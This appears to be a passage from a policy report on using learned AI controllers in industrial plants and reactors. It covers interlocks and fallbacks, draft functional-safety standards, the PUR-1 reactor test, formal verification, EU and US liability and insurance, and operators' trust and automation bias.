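This arrangement still requires an estimate of how often the interlock will have to act against the learned controller. If the controller drove the hypothetical reactor to its pressure limit once a year instead of once in ten, the same interlock would allow a burst vessel once in 200 years, ten times the tolerable rate. The company would have to buy a SIL 3 interlock that fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. Owners with little operating experience could assume the controller is bad and pay for the better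 interlock.

A conventional fallback can reduce the number of demands on the interlock if it takes over early enough. Suppose the interlock trips at 100 °C, the worst permitted command can heat the vessel by 2 °C a minute, and the fallback needs four minutes to stop the rise. The handover must then happen at or below 92 °C. If the process is most profitable at 95 °C, this margin costs the owner money every day, so the owner has a reason to argue for a smaller one.

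The protection must also be independent of the learned controller. It needs its own sensors, since a faulty shared thermometer could give the controller and the interlock the same wrong reading. The controller must also be unable to change the interlock's settings, which matters most for general-purpose agents because they can write code and use networks. Hazard analysis should also cover unusual combinations of commands. A worn valve usually fails alone, but a learned policy can move five valves at once, each within its permitted range, and reach a state that nobody considered when choosing the limits.

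A learned component could become part of the protection system itself if it could trigger shutdowns but not prevent them. A conventional interlock would still trip the plant independently, and a network detecting subtler signs could trip it as well. The assessor would only have to accept that the network cannot interfere with the interlock, which is much easier to show than how many emergencies the network will detect. CISA and ASD's ACSC anticipate something similar when they write that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to detecting "increasingly sophisticated faults" as operators gain experience.

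False alarms would be the main obstacle. A network that checked the plant every second and gave a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would shut it down nearly every day. Shutdowns and restarts have their own dangers, so what the standards call a "safe failure" is not always harmless. Requiring the alarm to persist for a minute would help, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency by a minute. Even so, the first certified learned safety function will probably be an additional trip like this, with no credit towards the plant's SIL.

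### Standards still in draft

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have begun to write rules for AI in safety systems, starting with a technical report, TR 5469, in January 2024. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second of these is the limits-and-fallback arrangement, which official guidance now covers. But a technical report describes methods without setting requirements, so a company cannot have a product certified against it.

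The successor, a technical specification called TS 22440, is supposed to contain requirements in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which the committee registered as a project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples of application. The series also covers AI that helps to verify safety functions, and the effect of security threats on an AI system's safety. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The series still appears to be in draft, and complete requirements are unlikely before 2027.

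If the new specification is published, assessors will know what evidence to request for a learned component. Companies will still have to produce that evidence, and the statistical work will be just as hard. The first certificates will therefore probably be for low safety integrity levels (SILs) and narrow tasks.

For now, the most authoritative advice for operators is the guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025. It is not binding, unlike the separate legal duties in the European Union's AI Act. The agencies say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and the three they list concern security. They recommend that plants set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and that operators add the AI's failure states and the steps for bypassing it to existing safety procedures. They are cautious about letting AI control equipment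 directly, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice.

The agencies define AI broadly enough to mislead a casual reader. Their definition includes conventional relay-style logic and some existing safety systems, which they class as AI without machine learning. A company using this definition could accurately report that AI performs its safety functions even if it had never trained a model.

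### A learned loop at a research reactor

Nuclear plants must have a regulator's licence as well as comply with standards. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles that base their scrutiny of an AI system on the consequences of its failure and how independently it acts. Even ordinary digital controls have been slow to win approval. PUR-1, a small teaching and research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, was the first in the United States licensed for fully digital controls. The conversion took four years, and the reactor's supervisor, Clive Townsend, spoke of "a large regulatory hurdle" in WISH-TV's *Purdue dedicates nation’s 1st digital nuclear reactor*.

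The same reactor has now run with a learned component in its control loop. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (23 September 2026) describes an experiment in which engineers adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically. This appears to be the test the researchers announced on 13 July. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) explains that the team began with an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says the learned model itself did the simulating. The laboratory's version is more plausible, because reinforcement learning normally produces a rule for choosing actions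 rather than a simulation.

The loop connected supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. It kept the reactor's power steady without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand. The learned model controlled a separate test rig in the reactor pool, not the reactor's own three control rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes this rig, in which a motor raises and lowers a rod of indium foils sealed in plastic. Moving this rod changes the nuclear reaction only slightly. Readings from the reactor's control system leave through a one-way link called a data diode, and commands can reach only the test rig.

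This is level 3 authority over one weak actuator, and its limits don't depend on trusting software. The rod's size restricts how much harm a bad command can do, and the diode prevents the outside computers from sending anything to the reactor's controls. Idaho National Laboratory says the approach fits the requirements of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because it works alongside the safety controls and does not replace them. The experiment gives no reason to think that the NRC would accept a learned safety function. The announcement gives no running time for the learned loop, so the experiment can't be added to the failure statistics.

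In slides from March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the work at Purdue's reactor, describes another design. The software first uses fixed rules to narrow the choice of actions. A trained network then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and a written scoring system rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. The safety check therefore depends on a learned forecast, as tearing avoidance did on DIII-D. If a bad forecast let an unsafe action through, the reactor's independent protection would have to catch it. Chatzidakis also notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit such systems.

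Cost is one reason to continue. Chatzidakis told Purdue University that staff in one remote control room might monitor several small reactors at once, which would make them cheaper to run. The work is also attracting funding. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the US Department of Energy have a partnership to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork. Faster paperwork could save applicants months, but they would still have to produce the evidence it describes.

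### What machine-checked proofs can reach

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input in a stated range, instead of observing the program for 342 years. This used to take experts years, so most projects didn't use it.

AI has made formal verification much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds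 data into a library. The average is about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point.

There would be too many AI-written proofs to review by hand, but a program can check them instead. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, verified program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. A safety assessor could therefore accept a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, and would need to read only the statement of what the proof shows.

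For these libraries, the proved statement is only that programs finish without a crash or a memory error, for inputs below 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. A program could meet that standard and still calculate the wrong valve position. Errors can also occur in the layers beneath the part that the proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran a verified compression program on many test inputs and found a memory error in the software that runs it. In a plant, the unproved part would include the wiring, the sensors and the valves, which can stick.

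In industrial control, easily produced proofs could be used immediately to verify the guard around the learned controller, which is the code that limits commands, hands over to the fallback and trips the plant. This code is short and conventional, and its requirements are already written down. Proofs could show that the guard enforces its limits whatever the network outputs. This would strengthen the case for levels 2 and 3 without anyone having to understand the network.

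Proving things about the network is harder, though not hopeless. Many networks consist of simple units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. If the range of possible sensor readings leaves *k* units undecided between the two, a verifier may have to consider up to 2^k cases:

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million, but 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

Verifiers avoid checking most cases individually by calculating upper and lower bounds, but these can be too loose. For example, if a network subtracts the output of one unit from that of an identical unit, and each output is between 0 and 7, the answer is always zero, but bounds calculated separately for each unit allow anything from −7 to 7. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases. In 2017, Stanford researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Plant controllers can be of similar size, so size will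 not always be an obstacle to verifying them, but it will be for language models, which have billions of weights.

Specifying what the network must do remains the deeper problem. Engineers can easily specify that a valve must never open beyond 60 per cent, but a simple limiter already ensures that. To prove that a network trips the reactor whenever a runaway begins, they must first define the beginning of a runaway in terms of sensor readings. If they can do that, they can usually program the definition directly instead of using a network. Learned safety functions are most attractive where nobody can write the rule, but without the rule, verifiers have no complete specification to check them against.

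Partial specifications could still help. Engineers might prove that a hotter reading never makes the network less likely to trip, or that the network always trips when the conventional interlock would. They could also try to prove that a controller keeps the whole plant within limits over time, but this requires a model of the plant, and any error in the model could invalidate the proof. None of these proofs would establish how many real emergencies the network detects, which is what a SIL requires.

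AI may even reduce the demand for learned safety functions. A model that can write proofs about conventional interlocks can also help design them, including ones too elaborate for engineers to have had time to check by hand. A company could then use AI heavily to design its protection without installing any trained components. An assessor would find that much easier to accept, and it could delay the first learned component at level 4 by years.

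## Liability and insurance

Under current EU and US rules, the plant's operator and its insurer pay for most of the damage that a controller causes despite interlocks, whether engineers wrote the controller or trained it. The EU has made it easier for injured people to claim compensation from software makers. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies, but these exclusions apply more clearly to language-model agents than to small trained controllers.

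### One cracked boiler

Suppose a gas-fired plant supplies heat to 20,000 customers in a town. Its operator bought the control system from a vendor, which had licensed a trained policy from a model supplier. The policy commands the burners and valves directly, within hard limits, so it has level 3 authority. One January night it turns a boiler up and down for hours. Every command stays within the limits and no interlock trips, but the repeated heating and cooling cracks the boiler. Nothing catches fire, but the town has no heat for two days.

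| Loss | Millions of dollars | Who probably pays in the EU | Who probably pays in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the plant | 6 | Operator and its property insurer | The same, or a regulated utility's customers |
| Lost sales and emergency heat | 3 | Operator, or its insurer if the policy covers interruption | The same |
| Burst pipes in homes | 2 | Vendor or model supplier, if the controller was defective | Often the householders' own insurers |
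| Injuries | 1 | Vendor or model supplier, if the controller was defective | Depends on state law and the utility's tariff |
| Lost trade at local businesses | 3 | Mostly the businesses | Mostly the businesses |

Under its contract with the operator, the vendor pays little towards the operator's own loss. Industrial suppliers commonly cap their liability near the contract price and exclude lost profits. If the control system cost 400,000 dollars, the operator could recover at most about 4 per cent of its 9 million dollar loss. After paying the claim, the property insurer can pursue the vendor in the operator's place, but it normally faces the same cap.

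### What householders can claim in the EU

A liability cap in a contract doesn't bind householders who never signed it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets them bring a claim without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The final text of the directive from the Council of the European Union counts software as a product. Only natural persons can claim, and they must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two. They can claim from the maker of the product, the maker of a defective component, or both. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, or financial loss without injury or physical damage. It would therefore cover $3 million of the $15 million in the example, and none of the damage to the plant.

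Several provisions bear directly on learned controllers. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

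Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A vendor might try this defence if its controller had learned the wrong goal from a good reward. But published research has described this kind of failure since at least 2021, so the vendor would have to explain why it did not test for it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that national drafts already differ on this defence. By the summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

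An operator that trained its own controller would face claims as the manufacturer, because the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. An operator that substantially modified a vendor's controller could face them too. Routine retraining that the vendor had allowed for in its risk assessment probably would not count as a substantial modification, but replacing the reward function might.

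Electricity is also a product under the directive. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable under the older product law after a voltage surge damaged household appliances. A power cut is different because the customer receives no electricity that could be defective.

The businesses that lost trade have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped them. It would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*),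 and it formally withdrew it in October.

IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's argument that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules. According to Wiggin, Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty". The withdrawal changes less for a plant operator than either comment suggests, because even under the directive, contracts and insurance would have determined who paid for most of the damage.

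### Which controllers the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI that apply before any accident. The high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

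The same amendments changed the definition of a safety component. A system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test based on the consequences of failure can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

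The boiler controller is hard to classify because the vendor sold it to save gas, but its failure left homes without heat in January. A plant with a spare boiler and a conventional fallback could argue that a controller failure would not endanger anyone, which would help keep the controller out of the high-risk category. Engineers already prefer this arrangement for technical reasons.

The Commission's draft guidelines, which it wrote before the amendments were final, favour a narrow reading. They add the condition that the operator be a company its government has designated as a critical entity, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one plant but not at another.

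The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The Commission classes fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre as high-risk but not forecasting of grid imbalances, even though it accepts that a forecasting error could affect the grid's stability. None of the energy examples is a trained policy that sets a plant's output. DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

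The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document the system, make it keep logs, and show that it is accurate and secure. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system. These people must be able to intervene and stop it, but they need not approve each command, so closed-loop control remains legal. The provider assesses its own compliance for most infrastructure systems, but a safety function usually needs an independent assessor.

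The amendments also require a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. That could exclude suppliers that refuse to explain how they trained a policy. Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Operators therefore have some reason to install controllers early and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

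Chemical plants are not on this list. A learned component in one could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, but the duties for such components start only on 2 August 2028.

### American utilities and the cost of a mistake

In the United States, state law decides most claims for injury and damage, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. If a regulated utility owned the cracked boiler, its state commission would also help decide who paid.

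Commissions let utilities recover reasonable costs through customers' bills. In a prudence review, the commission asks whether managers acted reasonably given what they knew at the time. If they did, each of the 20,000 customers would pay 300 dollars toward the 6 million dollars in repairs; otherwise, shareholders would pay for the repairs.

This gives utilities a poor reason to try learned control. Many of them pass fuel costs, and therefore fuel savings, straight to customers. Suppose the controller saved 500,000 dollars of gas a year, had a 2 per cent annual chance of cracking the boiler, and the commission would refuse half the repair cost. Customers would receive the whole saving, and shareholders would face an expected loss of

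0.02 × 3,000,000 = 60,000 dollars a year

The utility would need to keep at least 12 per cent of the savings to break even. A chemical company or data-centre owner keeps all of its savings, which is one reason to expect those sites to adopt learned control sooner.

Operators of the transmission grid and larger power stations also risk penalties for violating reliability rules. In 2005, Congress allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the limit has since risen with inflation. In 2008, a Florida Power & Light engineer switched off protective relays while looking for a fault, and a blackout followed. The utility agreed to a $25 million settlement. It would be hard to argue that a utility should pay less when the mistake is a learned controller's rather than an engineer's.

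A utility has more protection against claims from its customers. Its tariff, the approved terms of service, often excludes liability for interruptions unless the utility was grossly negligent. New York courts found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent over the 1977 blackout, but in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) the state's highest court ruled that the utility did not have to compensate a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs, because the landlord was the customer for that part of the building. Utilities have less protection in California, where courts have made them pay for wildfire damage caused by their equipment even when they were not negligent.

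Running a learned controller would probably not count as gross negligence by itself, but ignoring its alarms might. Lawyers and commissions could use the non-binding advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. A utility that let AI act without a person in the loop and kept no way to return to conventional control would have difficulty defending those choices.

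### What insurers now exclude

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses as they would for any other loss. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it with the period before insurers wrote exclusions for hacking.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, the kind that would cover claims from the town's residents. The main form defines generative AI as trained software that can produce "content or responses", such as text or code. This definition clearly includes a language-model agent, but it includes a small network that converts temperatures into valve positions only if a valve position is a "response", which a court would have to decide.

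Other policy wording is much broader. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a talk to London insurers, offered a specimen definition of AI that covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate decisions that can influence physical environments. It resembles the AI Act's definition but omits the reference to autonomy. A trained controller clearly fits it, and an insurer could argue that MPC does too. Hopkins paired the definition with an absolute exclusion for AI used "by any person or entity". The American insurer Berkley has added such exclusions to professional and directors' liability policies, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. A vendor whose policy contains this exclusion could be uninsured for its main product.

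An older kind of exclusion may matter more for the boiler itself. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists two cyber exclusions for engineering policies, along with a clause that affirms cover for onshore energy property. The milder exclusion, LMA5400, removes cover for losses from errors in operating a computer system, even when no hacker is involved, but restores it for a resulting fire or explosion, neither of which occurred when the boiler cracked.

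| Wording | Ordinary MPC | Small trained controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI exclusion (liability) | Probably not excluded | Unclear | Excluded |
| Absolute exclusion with the specimen definition (liability) | Arguable | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA5400 (engineering) | Excluded, except fire or explosion | The same | The same |

The number of plants with such clauses is unknown. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from insurers with ordinary state licenses. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

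Specialist insurers have begun to sell dedicated AI cover. AgentInsured lists limits of $9.25 million per customer from Testudo and $25 million or more through Armilla, but these figures are unconfirmed. Testudo's product is for generative AI, so it might not cover the owner of a boiler run by a small trained controller.

Insurers could instead set conditions. Hopkins suggests asking applicants who checks the AI's output, what training its users receive, how contracts divide the risk and how the system resists cyber-attack. An engineering insurer could also ask about the fallback, whether the interlocks are independent and how often staff have switched the controller off. Few plants publish such records, but most could show them to an insurer in confidence.

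### Whether unclear liability slows adoption

Gaps in insurance coverage support the case for expecting delay. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest because it arranges cover, but an operator that cannot tell whether its policy would pay for a 6-million-dollar boiler has good reason to wait before giving AI control of it.

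Plant owners, however, have always used equipment that nobody fully understands, and have managed the risk through contracts. At level 1, a person accepts each recommendation, so the operator is clearly responsible. At levels 2 and 3, the operator still chooses the controller, sets its limits and keeps the fallback. Google, Meta and ENEOS Materials put their systems into service before the new EU rules or the new insurance exclusions existed. But they are large companies and could absorb a loss that would ruin a town's heating utility.

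For learned controllers with written objectives, the second view is more convincing than the first. Unclear liability will probably add negotiation and some cost, and delay regulated utilities more than factories or data centres. The second view is less convincing for general-purpose agents that weigh outcomes themselves, because the new insurance exclusions apply to their technology by name, and an operator would find it harder to show that it had set reasonable limits on a goal that nobody wrote down.

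If plants bought their agents from only a few suppliers, insurers would also find it harder to spread losses. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, turning one error into thousands of claims. Suppose 50 plants each had a 2 per cent annual chance of the 15-million-dollar accident. If the accidents were independent, an insurer would expect to pay 15 million dollars a year, and six or more accidents in a year would happen less than once in a thousand years. If all 50 plants ran the same model with the same flaw, one cold week could cost 750 million dollars, so an insurer willing to cover any one of them might refuse to cover them all.

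## Whether operators trust learned controllers

A learned controller saves nothing if the staff on shift switch it off. Surveys suggest that most data-centre operators would accept AI's help analysing their plant, but fewer than a third would let it adjust the equipment. Much of this caution is reasonable. Too much trust is also a risk, because people who rely on automation for long enough tend to check it less and lose the skill to work without it.

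### Taking advice and giving up control

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, surveys their owners and operators every year. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers from April and May. Uptime asked which operational decisions respondents would let AI make, assuming the AI had been adequately trained on historical data.

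| What AI would do | Nearest level of authority | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data or rank alarms | 1 | 73% | 71% |
| Plan maintenance from predicted failures | 1 | 70% | 65% |
| Choose equipment settings within fixed ranges | 2 | 35% | 31% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 3 | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | — | 6% | 9% |

The 40-point gap between analysing data and choosing settings is far larger than any change between the two years. Samples of this size could differ by about 5 points by chance, so the drop from 35 to 31 per cent is weak evidence that trust is falling. Uptime also didn't specify the type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that many respondents were judging from reports about consumer chatbots, which have little in common with a small network that sets fan speeds.

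Answers to an older yes-or-no question from Uptime were less favourable. Uptime asked respondents whether they would trust a trained AI with operational decisions, and the share answering yes fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2024 (FOSS Force, 2024). But when Uptime offered a list of uses in 2025, only 6 per cent of respondents rejected them all. The yes-or-no question probably measured people's opinion of AI in general, which chatbots were changing quickly in those years.

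Reluctance to hand over control can also make financial sense. The data centre in the earlier example spends 1.4 million dollars a year on cooling, so a 10 per cent saving would be worth 140,000 dollars a year. Among 77 respondents who described a significant outage, 19 per cent put its cost at more than a million dollars. One extra outage of that size would cancel seven years of savings. The operator on shift would probably get some of the blame, but is unlikely to share in the savings.

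Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, calls cooling one of the most promising uses of AI in data centres but notes that it has little support among operators. Their common objections include losing control, not seeing how the system reaches its decisions, and having nobody accountable for the results. Vigilent, an American company that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage. It credits safeguards that switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem. With that fallback, a bad controller mostly wastes energy, which is much easier to accept than an outage.

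### Surveys of plants and factories

Outside data centres, most of the surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Schneider Electric, which makes automation equipment, commissioned a survey of 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries. About 32 per cent called more autonomy a critical priority for the next five years. Only 27 per cent named organisational resistance as a barrier, while 34 per cent named upfront cost and 30 per cent named old systems.

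Executives may underestimate resistance in the control room, and their answers about their own plants are hard to believe. Gear Technology India reports that 31 per cent of the same sample rated their operations "fully autonomous". Yokogawa's customers estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of their control points still need manual intervention, so the executives must have been using a very loose definition of autonomy.

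Datacor's *What 250+ chemical companies actually report about AI in the plant* (2026) describes a survey of process-industry companies by the research firm Tech-Clarity. Fully automated AI, which makes decisions without human involvement, came last among their priorities, behind better data and less manual work. The companies may distrust such AI, or they may have more urgent problems to fix, such as still copying readings by hand. Datacor, which sells software to such companies, paid for the survey.

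Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing* measured use rather than opinion, and found that 18 per cent of surveyed manufacturers reported using "Physical AI / closed-loop systems". That category is too broad to show how many of them have learned controllers.

### Why operators switch a controller off

Advanced control often moves equipment in ways that experienced staff would not. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, notes that operators who are used to single loops can find model predictive control (MPC) unintuitive and sometimes disable it. Unlike a PID loop, MPC may move four valves at once because of a disturbance it forecasts ten minutes ahead, so the operator sees the valves move for no visible reason. A trained policy can be even harder to follow because it has no forecast to display. Some operators at Yokkaichi asked to switch off their trained policy for much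 the same reason.

No company has published a systematic override rate for learned controllers. The best-known data concern much simpler equipment. In the early 2000s, the Honeywell engineers Desborough and Miller assessed about 26,000 PID loops and found that 36 per cent were effectively not controlling anything, often because staff had put them in manual. Worn valves and poor tuning cause many of these cases, so the figure isn't a direct measure of distrust, but it does show that sites don't always use the controllers they install. If a learned controller saves 10 per cent while it runs but operators leave it on for only 60 per cent of the hours, the site saves about 6 per cent.

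Operators sometimes reject software because they know about constraints it leaves out. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises papers for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. One paper, drawing on interviews with European transmission operators, covers software that relieves overloaded lines by switching connections. It reports that many promising academic methods fail in practice because they ignore voltage limits, the feasibility of switching, or coordination with neighbouring grids. An operator is right to reject a plan with these flaws, and a better explanation would not fix it.

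False alarms also wear trust down. Suppose a network checks a plant for faults every hour and a real fault is present in one hour out of 1,000. If it detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal hours, a year brings about

8,760 × 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 8 real alarms

8,760 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 88 false ones

Although the network is right 99 per cent of the time, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Staff will soon start to dismiss alarms, including the eight real ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about nine false alarms a year, so roughly half the alarms would be worth acting on.

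### Records and explanations

Utilities' more basic complaint is that they can't check afterwards what an AI system did. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable results limit its wider use. One expert told Wilden in October that most power companies "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Manufacturers have similar gaps. In Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), only 12 per cent were confident of passing an independent audit of how they govern AI, and 7 per cent had a tested plan for an AI incident.

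For a small trained controller, most of this is cheap to fix. A plant with 5,000 sensors that stores every reading at eight bytes, every five minutes, collects

5,000 × 8 × 105,120 ≈ 4.2 gigabytes a year

which fits on a memory stick. If engineers also keep each version of the network, they can feed it the old readings and obtain the same commands again. They still won't have a reason for each command in words, but they can vary the readings one at a time to see which of them changed the result. A language-model agent is much harder to reconstruct. It may have consulted documents that have since changed, its answers can vary from one run to the next, and its developer may have retired the model.

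Suppliers of power-plant controls argue that trust requires keeping AI as a layer on top of conventional control. Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operating data (Larson, 2026, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*). Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes AI as a layer that supports decisions and does not control the process directly. An article in POWER Magazine recommends that human operators keep final authority and be able to trace, audit and verify every decision.

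This position resembles PJM's, and it is sensible for a plant without records or a tested fallback. Siemens Energy and Emerson also sell the conventional control systems it would preserve. Taken literally, requiring people to verify every decision would rule out level 2, since nobody can review a new set of commands every five minutes all year. Reviewing the limits beforehand and a sample of decisions afterwards is more realistic.

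Weinschenk (2026) warns in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* that people may defer more to an AI tool when it adds a narrative account of its reasoning. People can easily mistake a fluent explanation for evidence that the advice has been checked. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded power lines, instead shows several plans with the evidence for and against each, so operators have to compare them.

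### Trusting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events, compared with 59 per cent for students whose usually reliable aid failed to prompt them. Weinschenk cites a study from the University of Western Australia in which pilots with more trust in AI were slower to override it, even when a collision was possible.

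Operators who only take advice from AI still face this danger. In March 2026, an Amazon engineer followed inaccurate guidance that an AI tool had taken from an outdated source, and the change caused an outage. The engineer had the authority to reject the advice but did not check it. The safety of a level 1 system depends on how carefully people check its output, so the 71 per cent of data-centre operators who would let AI analyse their alarms are also taking a risk.

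Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. Weinschenk cites a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors at centres that had started using AI in colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed, and looking for growths is very different from running a distillation column. Weinschenk acknowledges that direct research on data-centre staff is limited.

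A reliable controller makes the problem worse because operators get less practice at taking over. If a plant needs a manual takeover once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every five years. Weinschenk recommends regular manual drills for all staff, whatever their experience. Drills take working time, and estimates of a controller's savings should subtract the cost of that time.

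### Whether staged handover builds trust

Most suppliers and researchers recommend that learned controllers start by advising operators and take control later. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) argues that AI should enter grid control rooms step by step so that operators can learn and develop trust. In data centres, Smolaks expects advisory tools to build confidence, although they save less than full automation. The best example of this approach working is the ENEOS Materials plant, where operators reviewed the controller's settings for six months before it took over.

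There is little evidence beyond single cases. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions, which only gives advice. The operators completed every practice task, four of them without any help, but their average trust score was a moderate 69.2 out of 100. Three of them also rated the tool's ease of use, averaging 91.7, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their strong results.

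So operators can find a tool easy to use without fully trusting it. The tests included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, and nobody measured whether trust rose with experience, which Viebahn and colleagues call an open question.

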